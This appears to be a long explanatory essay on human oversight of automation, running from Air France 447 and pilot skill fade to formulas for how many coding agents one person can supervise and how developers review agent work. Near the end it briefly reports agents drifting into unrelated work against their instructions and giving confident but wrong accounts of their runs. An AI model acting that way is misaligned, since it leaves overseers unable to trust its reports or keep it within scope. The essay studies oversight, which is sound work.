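The pilots' computer only found short routes through forecast weather, but a language model can draft almost any kind of plan, including a list of what might go wrong with it. Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026), in *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, studied what happens when a software team leaves this to the model. They had three six-person teams at a digital agency build the same website landing page for a client over three sprints, which are two-week blocks that a team plans in advance.

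Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the planning for one team, which carried out the plan without taking part in any of the decisions. The second team planned without AI. For the third, Claude drafted the task list, the forecast and a list of risks. The team then reviewed the draft and held a compulsory session to find risks Claude had missed. Partway through the second sprint, the client asked every team to replace an animation library with a custom-built one, which meant reworking part of the design.

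| | AI planned | Team planned | AI drafted, team reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 23 min | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Total completion time | 78.5 hours | 91 hours | 82 hours |
| Risks listed in advance | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk capture rate | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Recovery from the client's change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Cost, including planning and rework | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

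The team with the AI's plan ran into more unexpected problems. The one that took the longest to fix was a clash between the page-styling framework that the AI had chosen and a component library that the client required. The team discovered it when that part of the work was 60% complete and spent 7.2 hours on repairs. The team that planned for itself had listed this clash as a risk and set aside 1.5 hours to test for it. People often find this kind of problem while they are deciding how to build something.

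Caraeni and colleagues define the capture rate as the number of risks a team listed divided by the number that materialised. The percentages match 4 out of 11, 11 out of 14 and 13 out of 15, so the total differs between teams and seems to include every risk a team listed. If so, a team could raise its rate by listing more risks, including minor ones. The number of risks each team failed to list is easier to compare. It works out at seven, three and two, which still favours the teams that took part in planning.

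The AI's plan may have been worse, or the team may have known less because it hadn't done the planning, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. The AI's failure to list the clash is a fault in the plan. The slow recovery from the client's change looks more like missing knowledge, because no team had planned for the change and all three had to work out which parts of the project it affected. But a poor plan can also be harder to revise. Nobody on that team had the job of reviewing the plan, so its results don't show how well an overseer would have done.

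Only one team used each way of planning, so any difference could come from the people rather than the method. Caraeni and colleagues report significance tests that treat the three sprints as the sample, but more sprints by the same team can't show how another team would have done. They rightly call the results preliminary. They also designed the hybrid procedure after studying what had gone wrong for the other two teams on the same landing page, which may have helped them aim the review at the right problems. That can't explain all of the hybrid team's results, since it found a problem with old styling code in the client's template that neither of the other teams had listed.

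Human planning compares less well on cost than on risk. Even including repairs, the AI-planned project was the cheapest, costing 13% less than the one the team planned alone. For a landing page, a manager could reasonably accept seven surprises in exchange for that saving. The hybrid cost only 1% more than the AI-planned project, which makes it the more attractive choice if the result holds for other teams.

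The hybrid team listed more risks than either of the other teams, even though it also saw the AI's draft before discussing the risks, which might be expected to cause anchoring. Caraeni and colleagues believe that the draft reminded people of kinds of risk they would otherwise have forgotten, and that the instruction to find what the AI had missed kept them from treating its list as complete. The pilots from Cheyenne had no such instruction and only had to accept a route from their program or develop their own. The hybrid team might have done even better if it had listed risks itself before seeing the draft, but none of the three teams tried this.

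## Taking over from automation: evidence from the cockpit

An overseer who has to take over from a machine mid-task must notice that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, choose a response and carry it out. A mistake at one step usually makes the next one harder. Much of the best evidence on takeovers comes from airline pilots, because flight recorders preserve what they did and said, second by second, and researchers can observe working pilots in realistic simulators.

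### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit, one to fly the aircraft and one to monitor. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet. A few minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots end a stall by lowering the nose, but this crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

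The final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, gives the times:

| Time | Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The speed display on the left side is correct again. |
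| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning, which had sounded briefly before, starts again and lasts 54 seconds. |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | Impact |

The copilots noticed the disconnection at once because it set off an alarm, but the faulty airspeed was much less conspicuous. Neither copilot mentioned the long stall warning, so they may not have noticed it at all. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and the BEA says the crew may not have picked out the new alarm from the noise.

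The copilots did worse at diagnosing the problem, and neither connected the missing speeds with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The computers had detected that the speed measurements disagreed, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The pilot flying may have thought that the aircraft was going too fast, partly because pilots wrongly associate the shaking of a stall with excessive speed. He may also have believed that an A330 couldn't stall. Its computers normally prevent stalls, but they stopped doing so when the speed measurements failed.

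Without a diagnosis, the copilots never agreed on a response. The monitoring pilot saw that they were climbing and rightly asked his colleague several times to descend, but he didn't name an altitude or an angle to aim for. The pilot flying reduced thrust, as he would if they were too fast, and seconds later applied full thrust, as he would in a stall.

He also had trouble flying the aircraft. To level the wings, he moved the stick almost from one stop to the other, and his nose-up inputs produced a climb of up to 7,000 feet per minute that used up the aircraft's speed. A little over two minutes after the disconnection, he correctly pushed the nose down, but this made the speed readings valid again and restarted the stall warning, which had stopped.

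The captain was in the cockpit by then, but he didn't identify the stall either. He had missed the events that led up to the fall, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything.

An unusually poor crew doesn't explain this. The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their speed indications in cruise and found that the pilots never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for that failure. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Air France 447 differed in its long climb, which the investigators could not fully explain. They pointed to surprise, confusing displays, poor communication and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. The accident shows that professionals can fail to recover even when the automation stops with a loud alarm, if they can't tell why it stopped. A single accident isn't enough to establish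 how much of the trouble came from years of relying on an autopilot.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people with the hardest parts of a job and removes the practice those parts require. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, so the operator keeps the tasks nobody knew how to automate and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

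A pilot who takes over needs skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become inexperienced again. The pilot's stop-to-stop stick movements over the Atlantic closely resemble her description, although an unfamiliar control mode contributed to them.

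The operator also needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is an understanding of how the plant behaves. People develop this understanding by applying it and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. The second is a sense of what the plant is doing now. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but the captain of Air France 447 had to do without it.

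Takeovers also tend to come at busy moments, such as the dispatcher's bridge closures. Bainbridge adds that taking over requires more skill than routine work, and that automation leaves the operator less practised.

Companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring task impossible, which seems too strong for planning assistance, because a dispatcher who can't reproduce the program's calculations can still know that a bridge is closed.

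She predicted that the first people to supervise an automated plant could rely on skills they gained by running it manually, but that their successors would lack those skills. She also predicted that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. A software company could face both problems if only its senior programmers learned to code before agents existed.

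The argument is persuasive about the direction of these effects, but it leaves open how quickly skills fade and which fade first. Two experiments with airline pilots help answer these questions.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly an approach route to New York in a NASA simulator. The pilots had to meet altitude and speed targets during the descent. They could leave it largely to the flight computer or plan it themselves and enter each step. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about something else to do with the flight, such as what came next, or about something unrelated. Each pilot answered eight times, giving 144 answers in total.

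| Situation | Answers | Task at hand | Other flight matters | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting a target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating it | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

Pilots thought ahead more when they used more automation, and they did not daydream more, as the automation's designers had hoped. Their minds did wander when the flight was going well and they had nothing to operate. A very good system creates those conditions most of the time. Casner and Schooler warn that simply removing the remaining faults from automation might lead pilots to think more about things unrelated to the flight.

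The pilots chose how much automation to use and rarely chose to use less, so the first row is only a rough guide. They also knew that someone was observing them, and the observation covered only a short, busy part of a flight. Pilots would probably daydream more during six hours over an ocean. This would not necessarily do harm, because the pilots in the study seem to have let their minds wander mostly at suitable moments. But a pilot whose mind is wandering when the autopilot disconnects has more to catch up on before he can diagnose the problem.

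### Which skills fade

Casner and Schooler also worked on a second experiment in the same simulator, published later that year. It tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, first with automation and then with parts of it switched off.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. Without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities during the arrival, and two strayed from the correct glide path on the approach. They controlled speed less well, missing 38% of the speed targets during an aborted landing in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

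The pilots found it harder to keep track of the flight, and they didn't consistently check where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight computer and its map, 15 of the 16 still tuned the equipment correctly. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the whole procedure without a significant error.

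The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify the fault.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their altitude |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their heading |
| False airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

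Noticing the problem was therefore easier than responding to it. The false airspeed reading resembled the failure on Air France 447, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the reading until the stall warning went off. Unlike the Air France crew, 14 of them lowered the nose at the first warning. But only five added thrust, and half the group set off the warning at least four times. The copilot had instructions not to help, so a normal crew might have done better.

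The researchers describe these weaknesses as skill loss, which is plausible but not certain. They tested each pilot once and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so they couldn't measure a decline. The pilots recalled being trained thoroughly in beacon navigation early on, but none still practised it. Hand-flying may have held up better partly because pilots practised it more, since 69% at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off. However, only 13% ever practised with the steering display off as well, and most still flew adequately without it.

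Pilots whose minds wandered more during the experiment made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings (.76). Perhaps pilots lose their skills when they don't follow the flight computer's work. Some pilots may instead be less attentive in general, and 16 people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

This half of the result is more worrying for planning assistance. A dispatcher who hasn't assigned an ambulance in a year will still know which buttons to press, but the experiment suggests that she may be slower to work out where all the ambulances are and what each should do next.

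### Skill loss in medicine and in a game

Doctors may lose skills in the same way. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues published a study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had begun using AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted the AI and 22.4% afterwards. This decline of about a fifth is worrying because finding adenomas helps prevent cancer. However, the study compared different patients before and after, so a change in who came for examination or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the decline.

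An online experiment found no such effect. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 189 people played a game in which they steered a square to intercept moving objects worth different numbers of points. An AI planned three interceptions ahead and suggested the first. People who always had its help scored about 10 percentage points higher than people who never did. Another group had help for eight minutes and then played alone for eight. Their scores fell when the help stopped, but only to about the level of people who had practised alone throughout. Workload ratings did not differ clearly between the groups.

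The players in the game, however, were beginners with no skill to lose. The experiment therefore tested whether help stops people from learning during their first few minutes, while the colonoscopy study followed established experts over months. Karny and colleagues expect more dependence in tasks that require strategy than in a game of quick visual judgements. They also suggest that the result may be relevant to assisted driving, but five of the eight authors work at Honda's research institute, which is a reason to want independent evidence before applying it to cars. The colonoscopy study is the better guide to what could happen to a skilled dispatcher or programmer, even though its design is weaker.

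### Accident counts and accident rates

Valerie Gawron's 2019 review covers 26 aircraft accidents and incidents that involved automation. In a later classification of these cases, pilots had lost track of the situation in 58%, had difficulty operating the automation in 36%, and were confused about what it was doing in 27%, with some cases counted under more than one heading. The automation's complicated logic contributed to 61% of the cases, and in 38% someone had selected the wrong mode or switched the system off by accident.

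The list shows how automation goes wrong, and that this happens with experienced crews outside the laboratory. It can't show whether automation does more harm than good. Suppose ten million flights would produce 20 crashes without automation and four with it, and three of those four happened because pilots misunderstood the computer. Investigators would write reports about the three crashes involving automation, but they would have no record of the 16 it prevented.

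Airliners had several fatal accidents per million flights in the early 1960s and have had well under one in recent years. Not all of this improvement is due to automation, because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training also improved over the same period. But it is very hard to argue from this record that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. Difficult takeovers are a drawback of a system that has on balance become much safer, as one would expect from the break-even calculation where failures are rare.

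### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea, called extended minimum-crew operations, and of flights with only one pilot throughout. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody can currently show that cruising with one pilot in the cockpit is as safe as cruising with two.

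Several of their reasons concern takeovers. The sleeping pilot would have to help in an emergency, but people can take up to 35 minutes to recover fully from waking. Most pilots in one of the experiments found it hard to stick to a fixed recovery period, especially when the person waking up was the captain. Crews also struggled to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. Pilots left alone reported being bored and had nobody to check their decisions. One pilot handling a medical emergency made a mistake in choosing an airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot came back.

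The lone pilot might also fall ill. In one simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that the other pilot was incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues found no sensor system that could match a human colleague.

In one favourable result, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal operation, though the experiment had few participants. Manufacturers withheld details of the systems they plan to build, so the study could assess only the idea and today's cockpits. It found that the arrangement has not been proven safe, but it did not prove that the arrangement is dangerous. A regulator that requires equal safety can refuse the arrangement because that safety is unproven.

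EASA accepted the conclusion and will focus on testing new cockpit technology with two pilots on board. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the decision in June 2025, four years after the project began. Air France 447 complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate over single-pilot operations. Two pilots were awake at the controls and a third arrived within 97 seconds, yet all three missed the stall, although it was the second pilot who noticed the climb.

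### AI assistants in the cockpit

A language model could in principle do some of a second pilot's checking. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants in simulator flights by 23 volunteer pilots of light aircraft. One, the chatbot Claude 3 Opus, had access to aviation manuals and videos and answered when a pilot asked it something. The other, LISA, monitored the flight and spoke up unprompted when it detected a danger.

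The first flight began with a partly failed engine. The only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute, when a healthy engine would show at least 2,650, and the only right response was to abandon the takeoff. About 80% of the pilots with LISA did so, but none of the pilots with the chatbot did. In the second flight, the engine was sound, but the pilots had to take off among high mountains in extreme heat. All the pilots with LISA climbed to safety, compared with four of the 11 with the chatbot.

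A chatbot can't help much with noticing a problem, because a pilot who hasn't seen the low reading has no reason to ask about it. It can also make a diagnosis worse. Two pilots consulted it during the second flight, and both crashed after it gave them a flap setting that suits most training aircraft but not this one. Arnold and colleagues blame the chatbot, which confirmed a mistake that many pilots were already inclined to make. It probably contributed, but at least five of the nine pilots who ignored it also crashed, so these two might have crashed anyway.

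The results for LISA warrant more caution than their size suggests. The researchers who tested LISA also built it, and half of them work at a private firm, Dynamic Object Language Labs. LISA draws on reports of past accidents, and both test flights imitated past accidents. Each flight also contained a serious hazard, so the study couldn't measure how often LISA would interrupt a safe one. The pilots were told to leave the autopilot off, so nobody had to take over from automation. The chatbot was a 2024 model, so its error about the flaps is little evidence of how often a current one would be wrong.

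## One person supervising many machines

Flying an airliner with one pilot instead of two would halve the number of people supervising it. Designers of uncrewed aircraft want to go further and have one person supervise several aircraft at once, and many programmers already supervise several coding agents this way. In both cases, the capacity a person gains by delegating goes to supervising more machines.

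### Neglect time and interaction time

Robotics researchers estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise effectively, from two durations. Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose a machine runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. It takes up 2 of every 12 minutes of the person's time, so she has time for 12/2 = 6 such machines. In general,

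fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The extra 1 is the machine she is working on while the others run.

If a supervisor must spend 2 minutes in every 12 on each machine, six machines keep her busy all the time, and she can keep up only if no two need her at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That would limit her to four machines, which keep her busy for 8 minutes in every 12.

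Real machines also wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each machine waits 3 minutes before she attends to it, the fan-out is 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3. The wait halves the number of machines she can supervise, even though she works as fast as before and the machines perform just as well.

The formula counts the time a machine spends waiting as time the supervisor spends on it. That is reasonable if she is idle because she hasn't noticed the problem, but if she is busy with another machine, the formula counts those minutes twice. She could run six machines with 3-minute waits and be busy 80% of the time, though on average two of the six would be waiting or under repair. Whether that is acceptable depends on the machine, since a coding agent that waits loses a few minutes but an aircraft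 that waits may fly into enemy fire.

### Why noticing takes so long

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of aircraft waiting for human help in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy targets on a schedule, and had to replan 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another. On average, aircraft waited 35 seconds while the supervisor dealt with another aircraft, 82 seconds while the supervisor worked out a solution, and 264 seconds because the supervisor hadn't noticed that they needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

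A problem that the supervisor hasn't noticed can last until she happens to look, whereas a queue lasts no longer than the tasks ahead in it, and she usually knows it exists. If she checks one machine a minute, in turn, a problem waits on average half as many minutes as there are machines, so each machine she adds makes her slower to notice trouble with the others. With three machines, the average wait is 1.5 minutes and the fan-out, the number of machines she can manage, is 3.9, so she can manage all three. With four, the wait rises to 2 minutes and the fan-out falls to 3.5, so she can't manage them all.

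An alarm shortens the wait only if the machine can detect its own problem. An aircraft can report a dead engine, but its navigation may drift slowly with no single event to report. Similarly, a coding agent that lacks information may stop and ask for it, while one that has misread a requirement keeps working.

The 264 seconds may be an overestimate. Cummings and Mitchell used mouse clicks to infer what people had noticed, so someone who studied the map for a minute before selecting an aircraft would have seemed unaware of the problem for that minute. Also, only three people tested each of the four versions of the software, since each person used only one.

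One version displayed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third added planning assistance, highlighting periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and recommending changes to the schedule. The fourth used management by exception, firing at targets automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Automation generally reduced the time people took to solve a problem. But people with the recommendations became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, partly because fixing one conflict sometimes created another, and they lost track of the aircraft. In the harder session, their aircraft spent longer in queues than those of people with management by exception (p = .009) and, on weaker evidence, those of people with the timeline alone (p = .07). Once Cummings and Mitchell included waiting, the predicted fan-out fell by 36% with management by exception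 and by up to 67% with the other versions.

### Approval or veto

Management by consent adds to interaction time because the person must approve every action. If approvals take one extra minute per cycle, the fan-out in the original example drops from 6 to 10/3 + 1, or about 4. Management by exception seems to save this time only for actions that the person lets through without looking. If she examines each action before the veto window closes, she spends the same extra minute. If six machines announce actions at once, a 30-second veto window leaves her 5 seconds for each.

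Experiments have slightly favoured management by consent over management by exception. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both with manual control in simulated uncrewed aircraft, and people performed best under management by consent, probably because manual control did not reduce their workload and management by exception left them too far removed from the decisions.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) added a version in which the machine only gives advice. Its 41 participants each completed four five-minute missions with four simulated surveillance aircraft. The aircraft photographed people on the ground, and either the participant or the aircraft labelled each person as a friend, an enemy or neutral. At the end, participants chose a convoy route to avoid enemies. The aircraft overlooked two targets in every mission and, whenever they did the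 labelling, got two labels wrong.

With advice, the aircraft suggested a label and the participant selected one. With consent, the aircraft selected the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. With veto, the aircraft's label took effect at once and the participant could change it afterwards, which gave her an even smaller role than a 30-second veto would.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
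|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than manual control and advice on the first three measures, and did not differ significantly from each other. Advice saved no effort, probably because participants still had to study each picture and choose a label. Participants corrected more wrong labels and found more overlooked targets with consent than with veto, but Rebensky and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences or for the choice of route.

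The scores suggest that oversight was poor in every version, even though participants knew that the aircraft made mistakes about one time in ten and they had to stay alert for only five minutes. If the scores count all 26 targets in a mission, the aircraft alone would have got 22 right, or 85%. With veto, participants raised this to about 23, a net correction of one error in four. With consent, they did only slightly better. Rebensky and colleagues also excluded six people with extreme trust ratings or extreme numbers of photographs taken by hand. Participants took these photographs to check for overlooked targets, so the exclusions may have removed some of the most careful overseers.

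### Long missions with little to do

On long missions, vehicles may need little help. If each one runs for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 11, and a person who supervises only a few will be idle most of the time. In the formula, this idle time counts as spare capacity, but Cummings and Mitchell point out that boredom, like overload, can reduce situation awareness.

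In 2013, Cummings and three colleagues had people supervise a team of simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants were distracted for almost half the time. But the second-best performer, who was distracted for nearly a third of the time, did almost as well as the best because he kept returning to the screen.

Looking away therefore did little harm if the person looked back often enough. A programmer may be able to answer email while an agent runs, provided that nothing urgent happens between looks, but a dispatcher's ambulance may reach the closed bridge before she looks back. Giving an idle overseer more machines might keep her attention on the screen, but it would also leave her less spare time if several failed together.

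### How many agents people run

Most programmers still run only one or two agents at a time. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that 84% of users never had more than two sessions active at once, while 4.7% reached four or more. Even the users who reached higher numbers spent over 80% of their active time with a single agent.

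OpenAI's data on its own agent, Codex, include more heavy users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. According to Vaughan (2026), about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time in the week he describes, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at once. The staff have unlimited use of Codex and know it unusually well, so their habits may be an early sign of how others will work, or an exception.

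A third source, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives a much lower figure, but it is weak evidence of how many people supervise agents in parallel. The paper sorts about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by their main activity. Testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines together made up 5%, so managing agents accounted for less than that. However, a programmer with five agents in five windows would probably appear in these data as five sessions of writing or fixing code.

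These counts don't measure fan-out, because an agent can run without effective supervision. The preference for one or two agents could reflect limited attention, but also cost, habit or a lack of separable tasks.

### Applying the formula to coding agents

The two features from the workload sum give a rough estimate of fan-out for coding. If the programmer ignores the agent while it works, her expected interaction time, for specifying, verifying and any repair, is 27.5 minutes for the routine feature and 75 minutes for the one with unwritten rules.

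| Feature | Agent's running time | Her expected time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 30 min | 27.5 min | 2.1 |
| Routine, faster agent | 10 min | 27.5 min | 1.4 |
| Unwritten rules | 30 min | 75 min | 1.4 |
| Unwritten rules, skimmed | 30 min | 29 min | 2.0 |

When the programmer's part takes longer than the agent's, the fan-out is below two, and a second agent mostly produces work that waits for her. A faster agent lowers the fan-out further. She can still finish a routine feature every 27.5 minutes, but starting more agents won't raise that rate.

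In the last row, she skims the code as in the earlier example. That lets her run two agents instead of one, but with the same increase in missed faults.

Actual runs are often very short. According to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, the median work step in Claude Code took about 45 seconds, although the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026. In Anthropic's session data, output averages 2,400 words per turn, which would take about ten minutes to read at an ordinary pace. These are averages of different things, so they can't simply go into the formula together. Still, a programmer who read everything could rarely keep a second agent supplied with work. Running times have probably grown since, because people now delegate larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced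 person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

Neglect time also doesn't fully free a programmer's attention. Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) knew that an agent might finish, stall or ask for something at any moment, so they tried to monitor it while doing other work. If this slows the other work, the formula underestimates how much attention each agent takes.

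Switching between agents also takes time. Cummings and Mitchell counted the time a person needs to remember where she was as part of interaction time, but they couldn't measure it separately. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several agents, usually three. One developer, on returning to the first window, couldn't remember or even find the instructions given to the agent there. If remembering adds a minute to each interaction in the original example, and each machine still waits 3 minutes, the fan-out drops from 3 to 10/6 + 1, or about 2.7.

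The formula also assumes that the machines are independent, which is often untrue of agents writing code. Two agents may edit the same file, or one may need something that the other hasn't finished. Three agents form 3 pairs that can conflict and six form 15, so conflicts may grow much faster than the number of agents. One developer found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Most of the others divided their projects so that agents wouldn't touch the same code, so the structure of a project may limit fan-out before the programmer's attention does.

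### Questions from several agents

Developers told Long and colleagues that errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but they missed these most consistently. Signalling every request more prominently would interrupt them constantly. According to *Calm Agent* (2026), grouping requests reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent one.

Agents can reduce the problem by looking for answers themselves or by doing other parts of a task while they wait. If an agent asks its question 3 minutes before it runs out of other work, it is never idle during a 3-minute wait, and the fan-out in the original example returns to six. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modeled these choices mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* and showed that no rule that considers each agent separately can always find the best policy, because every question one agent asks may delay the others.

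In one test, four purchasing agents shared a person who was available in a quarter of all periods. Each period of delay cost 1 unit per task, and each answer cost 0.5 units of the person's time. An agent that asked a question would wait four periods on average, for a total cost of 4.5 units. Searching the records instead had a 24% chance of success, so it would save 0.24 × 4.5, or about 1.1 units, on average. Because a search cost 1.5 units, an agent that considered only its own task would never search.

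Searching became worthwhile once the agents accounted for the delay they caused each other. Under a policy that included this delay, they searched 3.6 times per group of four tasks and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0. Costs fell by an average of 11%. This figure comes from only ten groups and varied widely between them, but the model predicts a similar saving of 9%. Coordination did not reduce costs when the person was always available and searching had a high cost.

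The person in this model answers correctly every time, however many questions she has already handled. A real overseer may get tired or start approving things without reading them, which would make sparing her a question more valuable than it is in the model. The model's agents can also identify exactly what information they lack. An agent that has misread a requirement doesn't ask about it, so managing questions better can't bring that error to her attention.

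### A dashboard for parallel agents

Long and colleagues built a tool to help developers plan parallel work and notice when an agent needs them. It shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same files, keeps summaries of each session, and flags agents that have stopped, finished or asked a question. Sixteen developers worked on one project with the tool and another without it, with six tasks and 20 minutes for each project.

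| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Felt in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

All the differences were significant except those in control and intervention success. The tool seems to have shortened the wait before a developer notices a problem, which was the largest source of waiting for the simulated aircraft. It also helped with planning, so the extra agent can't be credited to the alerts alone.

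Developers could keep track of more agents without feeling better able to correct them. One developer preferred working without the tool, partly because they feared giving up control, and admitted to "not thinking as hard" with it. The experiment didn't require anyone to review code or merge changes, and the researchers checked only that completed tasks corresponded to real changes in the code. In ordinary work, someone would also have to review the third agent's output, and the dashboard does little to make that quicker.

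## Reviewing the work of language-model agents

A programmer who runs three agents has three sets of changes to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 to find out how developers handle this. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched the run and reviewed the result, though they did some of these far more than others.

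### One task from start to finish

Suppose a programmer wants an agent to write the part of a gym's billing program that works out what a member owes. Approved charges add to the balance, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count.

Before the run, she writes a file of standing instructions that explains how the gym's code is organised and tells the agent not to touch the payment records. One developer in the interviews kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives. Several felt they had little control whatever settings they chose, partly because an agent sometimes follows its instructions and sometimes drifts into unrelated work.

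Next, she and the agent agree on a plan. She splits the billing work into pieces, so that this run has to produce just one function. A small piece leaves the agent fewer decisions to get wrong and gives her less to check. Deciding how much to spell out is harder. She knows without thinking that a refund lowers the balance, so she may not realise that she needs to tell the agent. One developer let an agent work on a project without guidance, and it made an important technical decision in one part and a different one hours later.

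A developer probably does something else while an agent writes a function. Most of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning during a run, and the few who looked at it skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers had already cut their tasks into small pieces. When a run is short and the task is simple, a developer loses little by waiting for the result. Watching also had limited value, because an agent's account of what it was doing could sound confident and still be wrong, and two developers said that correcting an agent mid-run worked badly. One of them usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

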